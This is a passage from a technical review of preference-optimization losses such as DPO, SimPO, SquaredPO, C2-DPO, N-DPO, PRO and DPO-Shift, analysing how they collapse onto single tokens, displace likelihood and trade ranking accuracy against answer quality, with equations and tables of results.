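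| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |

The last column can exceed the difference between the first two because the margin rises on some lists and falls on others. At β = 0.12, even a change of 2.7 moves the logistic function's input by only 0.32.

The loss only weakly opposes the offset, which allows it to form but doesn't explain what creates it. All positions and responses share the same layers, so parameter updates tend to move their hidden states together. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen driving responses also produced a long offset, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss seems to determine the offset's direction.

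### Keeping, transplanting and removing the offset

Li and colleagues tested whether the offset causes the collapse in four ways.

- **Keeping one part.** With only $\bar b$ added to the base model's hidden states, the collapse token became the most likely token at nearly every position of the rejected responses. With only $r_t$ added, it rarely did.
- **Transplanting the offset.** Adding $\bar b$ to the base model during generation made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length did not cause a collapse. Removing the component of $\bar b$ along that token's unembedding only made the model collapse onto a different token.
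- **Centering.** Subtracting $\bar b$ from the hidden states before computing the rejected scores prevented the collapse in the Llama-2 driving run. The offset stayed long but no longer pointed toward particular tokens.
- **Removing it afterwards.** Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of the collapsed model cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

The transplant and the removal are the strongest evidence because they change the offset directly without changing the weights. Centering is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe it as hiding the offset from the loss, but they center only the rejected side. An offset that lowers every score would still lower the chosen scores, shrinking the margin and raising the loss. Centering may therefore work by making the loss penalize the offset.

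### Fourteen of 17 base models

Li and colleagues repeated the driving experiment on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed, six of them within the original three passes and the others in runs three or six times as long. Twelve of those fourteen put most of the displaced probability on one token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse even at six times the original length. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B did not collapse either, but their runs were at most three times the original length.

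A run counts as collapsed if one token takes most of the displaced probability on rejected responses, even if sampled text looks normal. The count includes Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, although only 8% to 21% of their samples were degenerate. If a run counts only when most of its samples are degenerate, the count is 11 of 17. However, simple repetition checks can miss some failures, such as a collapse that begins only after the model has finished its answer.

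### Demand

The collapse depends on how strongly the offset favors one token. Li and colleagues define the dose as the offset's boost to that token divided by the lead that the base model's preferred token had over it. Across 510 checkpoints, no token took over most positions while its median dose was below 1, though a dose above 1 did not guarantee a takeover.

Losses differ in how far they widen the margin before their gradient becomes negligible. The logistic loss's gradient never reaches zero, but it falls to about 1% of its starting value once the loss's input reaches 5. Li and colleagues define a loss's demand as the per-token margin at which this happens. With per-token averages and β = 0.12, the demand is 5/0.12, or about 42 nats. SimPO's demand is 2.4 nats at β = 2.5 and γ = 1. DPO sums over the response, so with β = 0.1 and an average of 182 tokens, its demand is 5/(0.1 × 182),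 or about 0.3 nats.

The table shows Llama-2-7B runs on UltraFeedback pairs. Budgets are multiples of three passes over the data, and the win rate is how often a public reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the base model's.

| Loss | Budget | Demand | Dose | Degenerate samples | Held-out pairwise accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 0.68 | 25% |
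| Per-token ranking with a reference | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 0.68 | 26% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 0.70 | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 0.76 | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 0.63 | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.64 | 66% |

Adding a reference model didn't help because it only subtracts a fixed number from each margin. For the worked pair from the first section, the reference's per-token gap is −0.43, so the policy gap at which the loss flattens would move from 41.7 to 41.2. The margin still doesn't change when the per-token log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount.

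SimPO's demand is about nine times DPO's. With three times the budget, SimPO's offset concentrated on fewer tokens until the dose passed 1, and the same happened with Llama-3.1-8B. Demand limits the margin between the two scores but not how far both can fall together, so a moderate demand may only delay the collapse.

Demand is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which gives a demand of about 92 nats, but no run with summed scores reached a dose above 1. Conversely, per-token ranking at β = 10 has a demand of only 0.5, yet its samples still deteriorated, though they didn't collapse onto a single token. The SimPO run at the shorter budget failed in the same way, producing strings of unrelated words that repetition counts don't detect. Summing the scores seems to protect the model in some way that demand doesn't measure.

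### SimPO from a fine-tuned checkpoint

Most of these runs started from base models, but developers normally apply preference losses after supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues therefore also trained SimPO from its developers' fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint with the official settings. No token took over within three times the base budget, and no token's median dose reached 0.4. The offset's length still grew from 33 to 77, and the win rate against the starting checkpoint fell from 63% at the base budget to 34% at three times that budget.

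They argue that fine-tuning should only delay collapse, because it barely increased the lead a rare token must overcome. The comparison can't settle this, because the run from the fine-tuned checkpoint also used about a quarter as many steps as the SimPO runs that collapsed, and 60% of their peak learning rate. Meng and colleagues themselves warn that too high a learning rate can make SimPO produce incoherent or completely repetitive text. The evidence for total collapse therefore comes mainly from per-token losses, base models and long training. Each result outside the main settings also comes from a single random seed.

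### Penalizing the offset

The proposed remedy combines centering with a penalty on the offset's length, how strongly it favors particular tokens, or both. On the driving data, it also includes a term that raises the chosen response's likelihood. Four base models had each collapsed without the remedy. With it, at the same budgets, no token received more than 20% of the displaced probability, and pairwise accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.96.

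The likelihood term alone, DPOP, and N-DPO, none of which controls the offset, did worse on Llama-2 at three times the base budget, each leaving 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on one rare token. N-DPO, from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026), penalizes changes in the pair's total length-normalized probability. This was a severe test for it, because Im and colleagues designed it for DPO and SimPO, not for a four-way ranking loss with such a high demand.

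On UltraFeedback, controlling the offset added little to the quality of the answers. The full remedy had a win rate of 65% against the base model, compared with 64% for the likelihood term alone. Centering with a penalty but no likelihood term reached only 17%, so preventing one token from taking over is evidently not enough to keep the text good.

### Ranking accuracy and judged quality

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out responses better tended to write worse answers. The rank correlation between pairwise accuracy and win rate was −0.78 when one reward model judged the answers and −0.79 when another did.

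Most of this correlation comes from the difference between two groups of runs. The six runs that used DPO or included a likelihood term had accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66 and win rates of 52% to 68% with the first judge. The other eleven had accuracies of 0.67 to 0.76 and win rates of 6% to 26%. Among those eleven, the correlation computed from the rounded figures is only about −0.3. The results show that high accuracy can accompany very poor text, but they don't show that each gain in accuracy lowers the quality of the text.

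In the SimPO runs from the fine-tuned checkpoint, pairwise accuracy rose from 0.62 at the start to 0.67 at the base budget and 0.75 at three times that budget, while the answers first improved and then became worse than the checkpoint's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had found the same pattern when training Pythia-2.8B with DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from the reference, the win rate fell even though accuracy and test loss kept improving.

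Other measures computed on fixed pairs have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit rewards and its win rate. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that very large gaps between the log-probabilities of better and worse responses were associated with lower win rates. By contrast, *Multi-PrefDrive*, the earlier driving work behind the *ECHO* lists, credited its better driving scores to a large margin between correct and incorrect actions.

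*Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains why this happens. Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce those responses, so a model can order two answers correctly even if it would almost never write either.

The offset may give an earlier warning. In seven of nine collapsing base models, the token that eventually took over was among the eight that the offset raised most, up to 1,200 steps before it took over. Li and colleagues checked for this signal only after the runs had finished, so nobody has yet used it to stop a run before it collapsed. Judging samples during training would also catch the strings of unrelated words that appear without any single token taking over.

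## Losses that fix the absolute level of probability

DPO's loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses shift by the same amount. Several methods remove this invariance to try to stop chosen responses from becoming less likely. Some replace the KL divergence in the objective behind DPO, while others add a penalty or change the weights on the two responses. However, a loss can depend on a common shift without preventing it.

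### f-DPO

The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, which measure the distance between policy and reference by

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f\big(t(y)\big), \qquad t(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad f(1)=0.$$

Choosing $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. In 2024, Wang and colleagues put other convex functions into the RLHF objective and derived a family of losses called f-DPO:

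$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

If an optimal policy gives both responses some probability, moving a little probability from one to the other can't improve the objective, so $r - \beta f'(t)$ must be the same for both. The reward difference is therefore $\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)$, which is substituted into the Bradley-Terry model. For KL, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$, and the constant 1 cancels in the difference, leaving the DPO loss.

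*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that $f$ does not have to be convex. The derivation works whenever every optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. If $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, this condition holds exactly when the limit is −∞.

### Penalizing only the responses in the data

The same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalizes changes in probability only for responses in the dataset. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) proved this for KL in *C2-DPO*, and Pipano and colleagues extended it to other choices of $f$. The argument above still works because the derivative with respect to one response's probability involves only that response's own penalty.

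The optimal policy, however, gives every response in the data at most $c$ times its reference probability if $f$ has its minimum at $c \le 1$ and some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it. The second condition is likely to hold when the data contain only two responses per prompt. The bound holds because moving any excess probability to the outside response would lower the penalty without lowering the expected reward. For $t\log t$, $c = 1/e$, so the chosen and rejected responses both lose at least 63% of their reference probability.

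Pipano and colleagues call $f$ displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or higher. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. An earlier f-DPO loss, χPO, uses $\tfrac12(t-1)^2 + t\log t$, which has its minimum at 0.57.

But the loss does not determine where $f$ has its minimum. Adding $k(t-1)$ to $f$ moves the minimum without changing the full divergence, because the probabilities sum to one, and the added term cancels in the f-DPO loss. For example, $t\log t - t + 1$ has its minimum at 1 and so counts as displacement-resistant, but it gives exactly the DPO loss. The bound of 1/e describes one of many objectives that lead to DPO. Asadi and colleagues also found that raising β in DPO kept the model closer to its reference on sampled responses, even though the loss contains no explicit penalty on those responses.

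### Why only the KL form ignores a common shift

A short derivation, not taken from these papers, shows that DPO is the only smooth f-DPO loss with this invariance. Multiplying both responses' probabilities by $c$ multiplies $t_w$ and $t_l$ by $c$. For the loss to stay the same on every pair, $f'(ct) - f'(t)$ must not depend on $t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

$$c f''(ct) = f''(t), \qquad\text{so at } t=1, \qquad f''(c) = \frac{f''(1)}{c}.$$

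Integrating gives $f'(t) = k\log t + m$ for constants $k$ and $m$. Integrating again, with $f(1)=0$, gives

$$f(t) = k\,t\log t + (m-k)(t-1).$$

The last term adds nothing to the divergence, so what remains is $k$ times KL, and $k$ merges with β.

Adding the same constant to both responses' rewards still leaves every f-DPO loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities has the same effect only when the score is a logarithm.

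### What SquaredPO does after a common fall

For SquaredPO, $f'(t) = (\log t)/t$, so the score is the log-ratio divided by the probability ratio. Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with a separate coefficient, β/t, for each response. As a chosen response becomes less likely, its coefficient rises, and they expect this to counteract the fall in probability.

The table gives the difference between the two scores, before multiplication by β, for pairs whose log-ratios always differ by 1.

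| Log-ratios of chosen and rejected | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 5.67 | −0.10 |
| 0 and −1 | 1 | 1.63 | 2.72 |
| −2 and −3 | 1 | 1.09 | 45.5 |

When both responses in a correctly ordered pair become less likely, SquaredPO's score difference grows and its loss falls. For the worked pair from the first section, at β = 0.1, lowering both log-probabilities by 10 takes the loss from 0.20 to practically zero. The loss then stops pushing the two responses apart, which limits how far they fall, but it does not pull them back up. If the chosen response has fallen further than the rejected one, the score difference is large and negative, and the loss pushes the pair hard toward the correct order.

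The first row shows a side effect of the nonconvex $f$. The score $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$, so SquaredPO pushes a chosen response's probability down once it is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. A factor of 2.7 is a very small change for a whole response of hundreds of tokens.

Pipano and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries, with β = 0.01 for every loss. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with the starting model's.

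| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it was never much better than the model it started from. The comparison is hard to interpret because both methods used the same β, and a larger β might have prevented DPO's decline too. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability, SquaredPO's gradient on the rejected response first grows and then shrinks, reaching 1% of its starting strength at a log-ratio of about −5.4. DPO's gradient doesn't fall to 1% until the log-ratio reaches −529.

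SquaredPO still made the chosen responses less likely, but by less than DPO did. Of the responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three epochs with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates after one epoch were 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO, a difference within the uncertainty. Unlike most of the alternatives, SquaredPO needs no additional hyperparameter.

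### Adding a likelihood term

An older remedy, used by several groups in 2024, is to add $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ to the DPO loss. This raises the incentive coefficient $d_w$ by α and does not change $d_l$. For the worked pair, both coefficients are 0.040 under DPO, so α = 0.04 raises the ratio $d_w/d_l$ from 1 to 2. The ratio keeps growing as training separates the pair, because DPO's contribution to both coefficients shrinks while α stays constant. Eventually, training mostly teaches the model to imitate the chosen responses. DPO-Positive (DPOP) instead adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

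An added likelihood term raised refusals less than data filtering did in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, and Im and colleagues found a larger cost in chat quality after training on UltraFeedback. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 20.1% | 4.1% |
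| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% |

With Mistral, the likelihood term raised the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.9 points, while DPO lowered it by 2.8. A likely reason for the poor chat results is that other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and imitating those responses can undo some of an instruction-tuned model's earlier tuning.

### C2-DPO's constraint on the pair

Asadi and colleagues explain the problem by counting equations. Suppose a loss is minimized at a particular preference probability, such as 90%. Reaching it fixes the margin, but that gives only one equation, which can't determine the probabilities of both responses.

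C2-DPO (Constrained Controlled DPO) adds a second equation, which requires $\varphi(\pi(y_w\mid x)) + \varphi(\pi(y_l\mid x))$ to equal the same sum under the reference model for some increasing function φ. One response can then gain probability only if the other loses it, and since the target margin is positive, the chosen response gains. If φ is the logarithm, the two log-ratios must sum to zero, so a margin of 4 means a log-ratio of 2 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one.

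In training, the constraint becomes a penalty. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C2\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(a-b)\big) + \lambda(a+b)^2.$$

The worked pair's penalty rises from 0 to 400λ when both log-probabilities fall by 10. A drop of only 0.5 in each log-ratio makes their sum −1 and, with λ = 0.01, changes the incentive coefficients from 0.040 each to 0.060 for the chosen response and 0.020 for the rejected one.

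This symmetry is undesirable when both answers are poor, because a good policy would make both less likely and the penalty discourages that. It can also limit the margin between short answers. If a one-token preferred answer has probability 0.9, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.105, so under the exact constraint the rejected answer's log-probability could fall by no more than that. The penalty allows a larger margin but adds a hyperparameter, λ. Asadi and colleagues report that C2-DPO did better than DPO on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored from 1 to 10, using two datasets and three models of up to 13 billion parameters.

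### N-DPO's penalty on total probability

N-DPO fixes a different quantity. Im and colleagues start from the idea that training should preserve the total probability of the two responses. They use length-normalized probabilities, $\bar\pi(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and add to length-normalized DPO the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

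Without normalization, the more likely response would dominate the total. In the worked pair, the chosen response is $e^{42}$ times as likely as the rejected one, so the penalty would in effect apply only to the chosen response. With normalization, the total is 0.513 under the reference model and 0.524 under the policy, and it drops to 0.390 after the common fall of 10. However, the normalized total is a sum of average per-token probabilities rather than a real probability, so preserving it does not preserve the probability left for other responses.

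N-DPO had higher length-controlled win rates than DPO on all three models tested: 25.0% against 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 25.5% against 23.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 9.9% against 9.0% for OLMo-7B. Some of the gain may come from length normalization. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to length-normalized DPO gained 0.7 to 1.9 points. On the knowledge and reasoning tests, the Llama model's average rose by 3.0 points with N-DPO and fell by 3.3 with DPO.

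The cost is a smaller margin. For Llama, raising λ from 0.025 to 0.1 lowered the average reward margin from 3.30 to 3.05.

Im and colleagues also asked which tokens cause displacement. After DPO training of the Llama model, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10. A few tokens can therefore account for much of the fall in a response's probability. The penalty's gradient is largest for unlikely tokens, which should help correct such outliers. It did for Llama, but for Mistral the lowest 5% or so of token log-ratios had a lower average with N-DPO (−6.0) than with DPO (−4.1).

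### PRO's comparison with every other response

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the missing information to a regularizer inside the DPO loss. Suppose annotators prefer the first of two responses with probability $p$, and let $u$ be the difference between the implicit rewards. Since $\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u) = u$, the expected DPO loss is

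$$-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)u \;-\; \tfrac12\big(\log\sigma(u)+\log\sigma(-u)\big).$$

The first term rewards separation in proportion to how strongly annotators favor the response. It is linear in $u$, so it splits into one term for each response's log-probability. The second term doesn't depend on the label and is lowest at $u = 0$, where the policy adds no preference to the reference model's. For the worked pair, with $u = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, the two terms are −0.2 and 0.713, which add up to 0.513, as before.

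Because the regularizer needs no labels, it could be computed on any two responses, including ones outside the data. If it covered all possible responses, it would be lowest only when the policy equaled the reference model. DPO computes it only on labeled pairs, so adding the same amount to the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair doesn't change it. Guo and colleagues call this "likelihood underdetermination".

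Enumerating every response is infeasible, so PRO groups all unlabeled responses into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses, which takes almost no computation. The version for preference pairs, PRO-P, is DPO with extra comparisons in which each labeled response ties with the hyper response.

In an earlier example, the chosen response's probability fell from 0.4 to 0.04 and the rejected response's from 0.1 to 0.01, with no change in the DPO loss. If the original policy is the reference, the probability of each labeled response relative to the hyper response falls by a factor of 19. At β = 1, the regularizer for each of these comparisons rises from 0 to 0.83.

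For long responses, the hyper response has probability almost exactly one under both models, so its log-ratio is close to zero. The ties then pull each labeled response's log-ratio toward zero. If labeled responses and the hyper response have equal weight in the comparisons, the best log-ratios at β = 0.1 are about 5.3 for the chosen response and −5.3 for the rejected one. PRO-P therefore has a finite optimum even when one response always wins, as IPO does, but it also fixes the common level of the log-ratios.

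PRO does not specify how probability should move among the unlabeled responses. Guo and colleagues accept this, arguing that PRO fixes the total probability of these responses and that most of them start out extremely unlikely. But when that total starts near one, fixing it does not stop probability from moving from good unlabeled responses to bad ones.

They trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over a range of β values. The baselines included KTO, which scores responses separately. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

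| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| PRO-P | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 |

PRO introduces a hyperparameter, α, that sets the strength of the regularizer and can greatly affect the results. In a test with separate good and bad labels, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses. The first run produced many meaningless tokens and had a win rate of 5.6%. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't solve the problem, but raising α to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%.

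### DPO-Shift's smaller push on the rejected response

A simpler change is to weaken the push on the rejected response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its log-ratio by a factor $q$ below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO\text{-}Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta a - q\beta b\big).$$

The ratio of incentive coefficients is then always $1/q$. In the first section's example, both log-probabilities moved in the desired directions when this ratio was between 1.2 and 3.3, which corresponds to $q$ between 0.30 and 0.83.

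Yang and colleagues prove that the chosen response's gain over DPO in one step is proportional to $1-q$ times the inner product of the two responses' gradients. This gain usually comes with slower growth in the margin. For the gradients in the earlier table on displacement, whose inner product was 1.6, setting $q$ = 0.5 changes the chosen log-probability's rate of change from −0.6 to 0.2 but slows the margin's growth from 1.8 to 0.6. On UltraFeedback, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of test pairs. For the others, a smaller $q$ leaves the chosen response with a lower log-probability than DPO would.

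The DPO-Shift loss decreases when both log-probabilities rise by the same amount, but it sets no target level for them. At β = 0.1 and $q$ = 0.9, the worked pair's loss is 0.521. It rises to 0.563 if both log-probabilities fall by 10 and drops to 0.482 if both rise by 10.

The method also loses invariance to reward shifts. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms that cancel in DPO's derivation leave a remainder of $(1-q)\beta\log Z(x)$ here, which the DPO-Shift loss omits. At $q = 0.9$, adding 5 to both rewards would change the input to the logistic function by 0.5.

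Llama 3-8B trained on UltraFeedback with $q$ = 0.95 had a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen test responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. The average log-probabilities per token were −1.5 and −2.9. The effect on the quality of the model's own answers was smaller. On MT-Bench, the best fixed value, $q$ = 0.9, scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51, but $q$ = 0.5 scored only 6.12. With Qwen 2-7B, no fixed value did better than DPO, although some schedules that changed $q$ during training did. Yang and colleagues also report consistent wins over DPO when $q$ was near 1, but they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favors a method that keeps those answers likely.

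Going the other way was disastrous. With $q$ = 1.05, the Llama model soon produced unreadable text.

### Scoring each response separately

Another option is to drop the difference altogether. DIL-BCE, the imitation-learning loss whose coefficients appeared in the section on displacement, can be written as

$$-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b).$$

The chosen response has to become more likely than under the reference model, and the rejected one less likely. For the worked pair, the loss is 0.25. It rises to 8.0 after both log-probabilities fall by 10, and almost all of that comes from the chosen response. Of the methods compared here, this one protects most directly against displacement, but with Qwen2.5-7B it scored slightly below DPO in Chen and colleagues' benchmark tests.

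KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses separate utility functions for desirable and undesirable responses, so it can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer and doesn't need paired responses.

Preference labels show only which of two responses is better, so scoring each response separately requires an assumption that the labels don't support. A chosen response may be bad and a rejected one excellent, but DIL-BCE still pushes the chosen response above its reference probability and the rejected one below. Like DPO-Shift, DIL-BCE is not invariant to reward shifts, because adding a constant to both scores changes the loss.

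Separate scoring does not prevent other kinds of over-optimization either. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 over the run, and the win rate fell by 6.64 points. PRO's response lengths and win rates stayed close to their first measurements.
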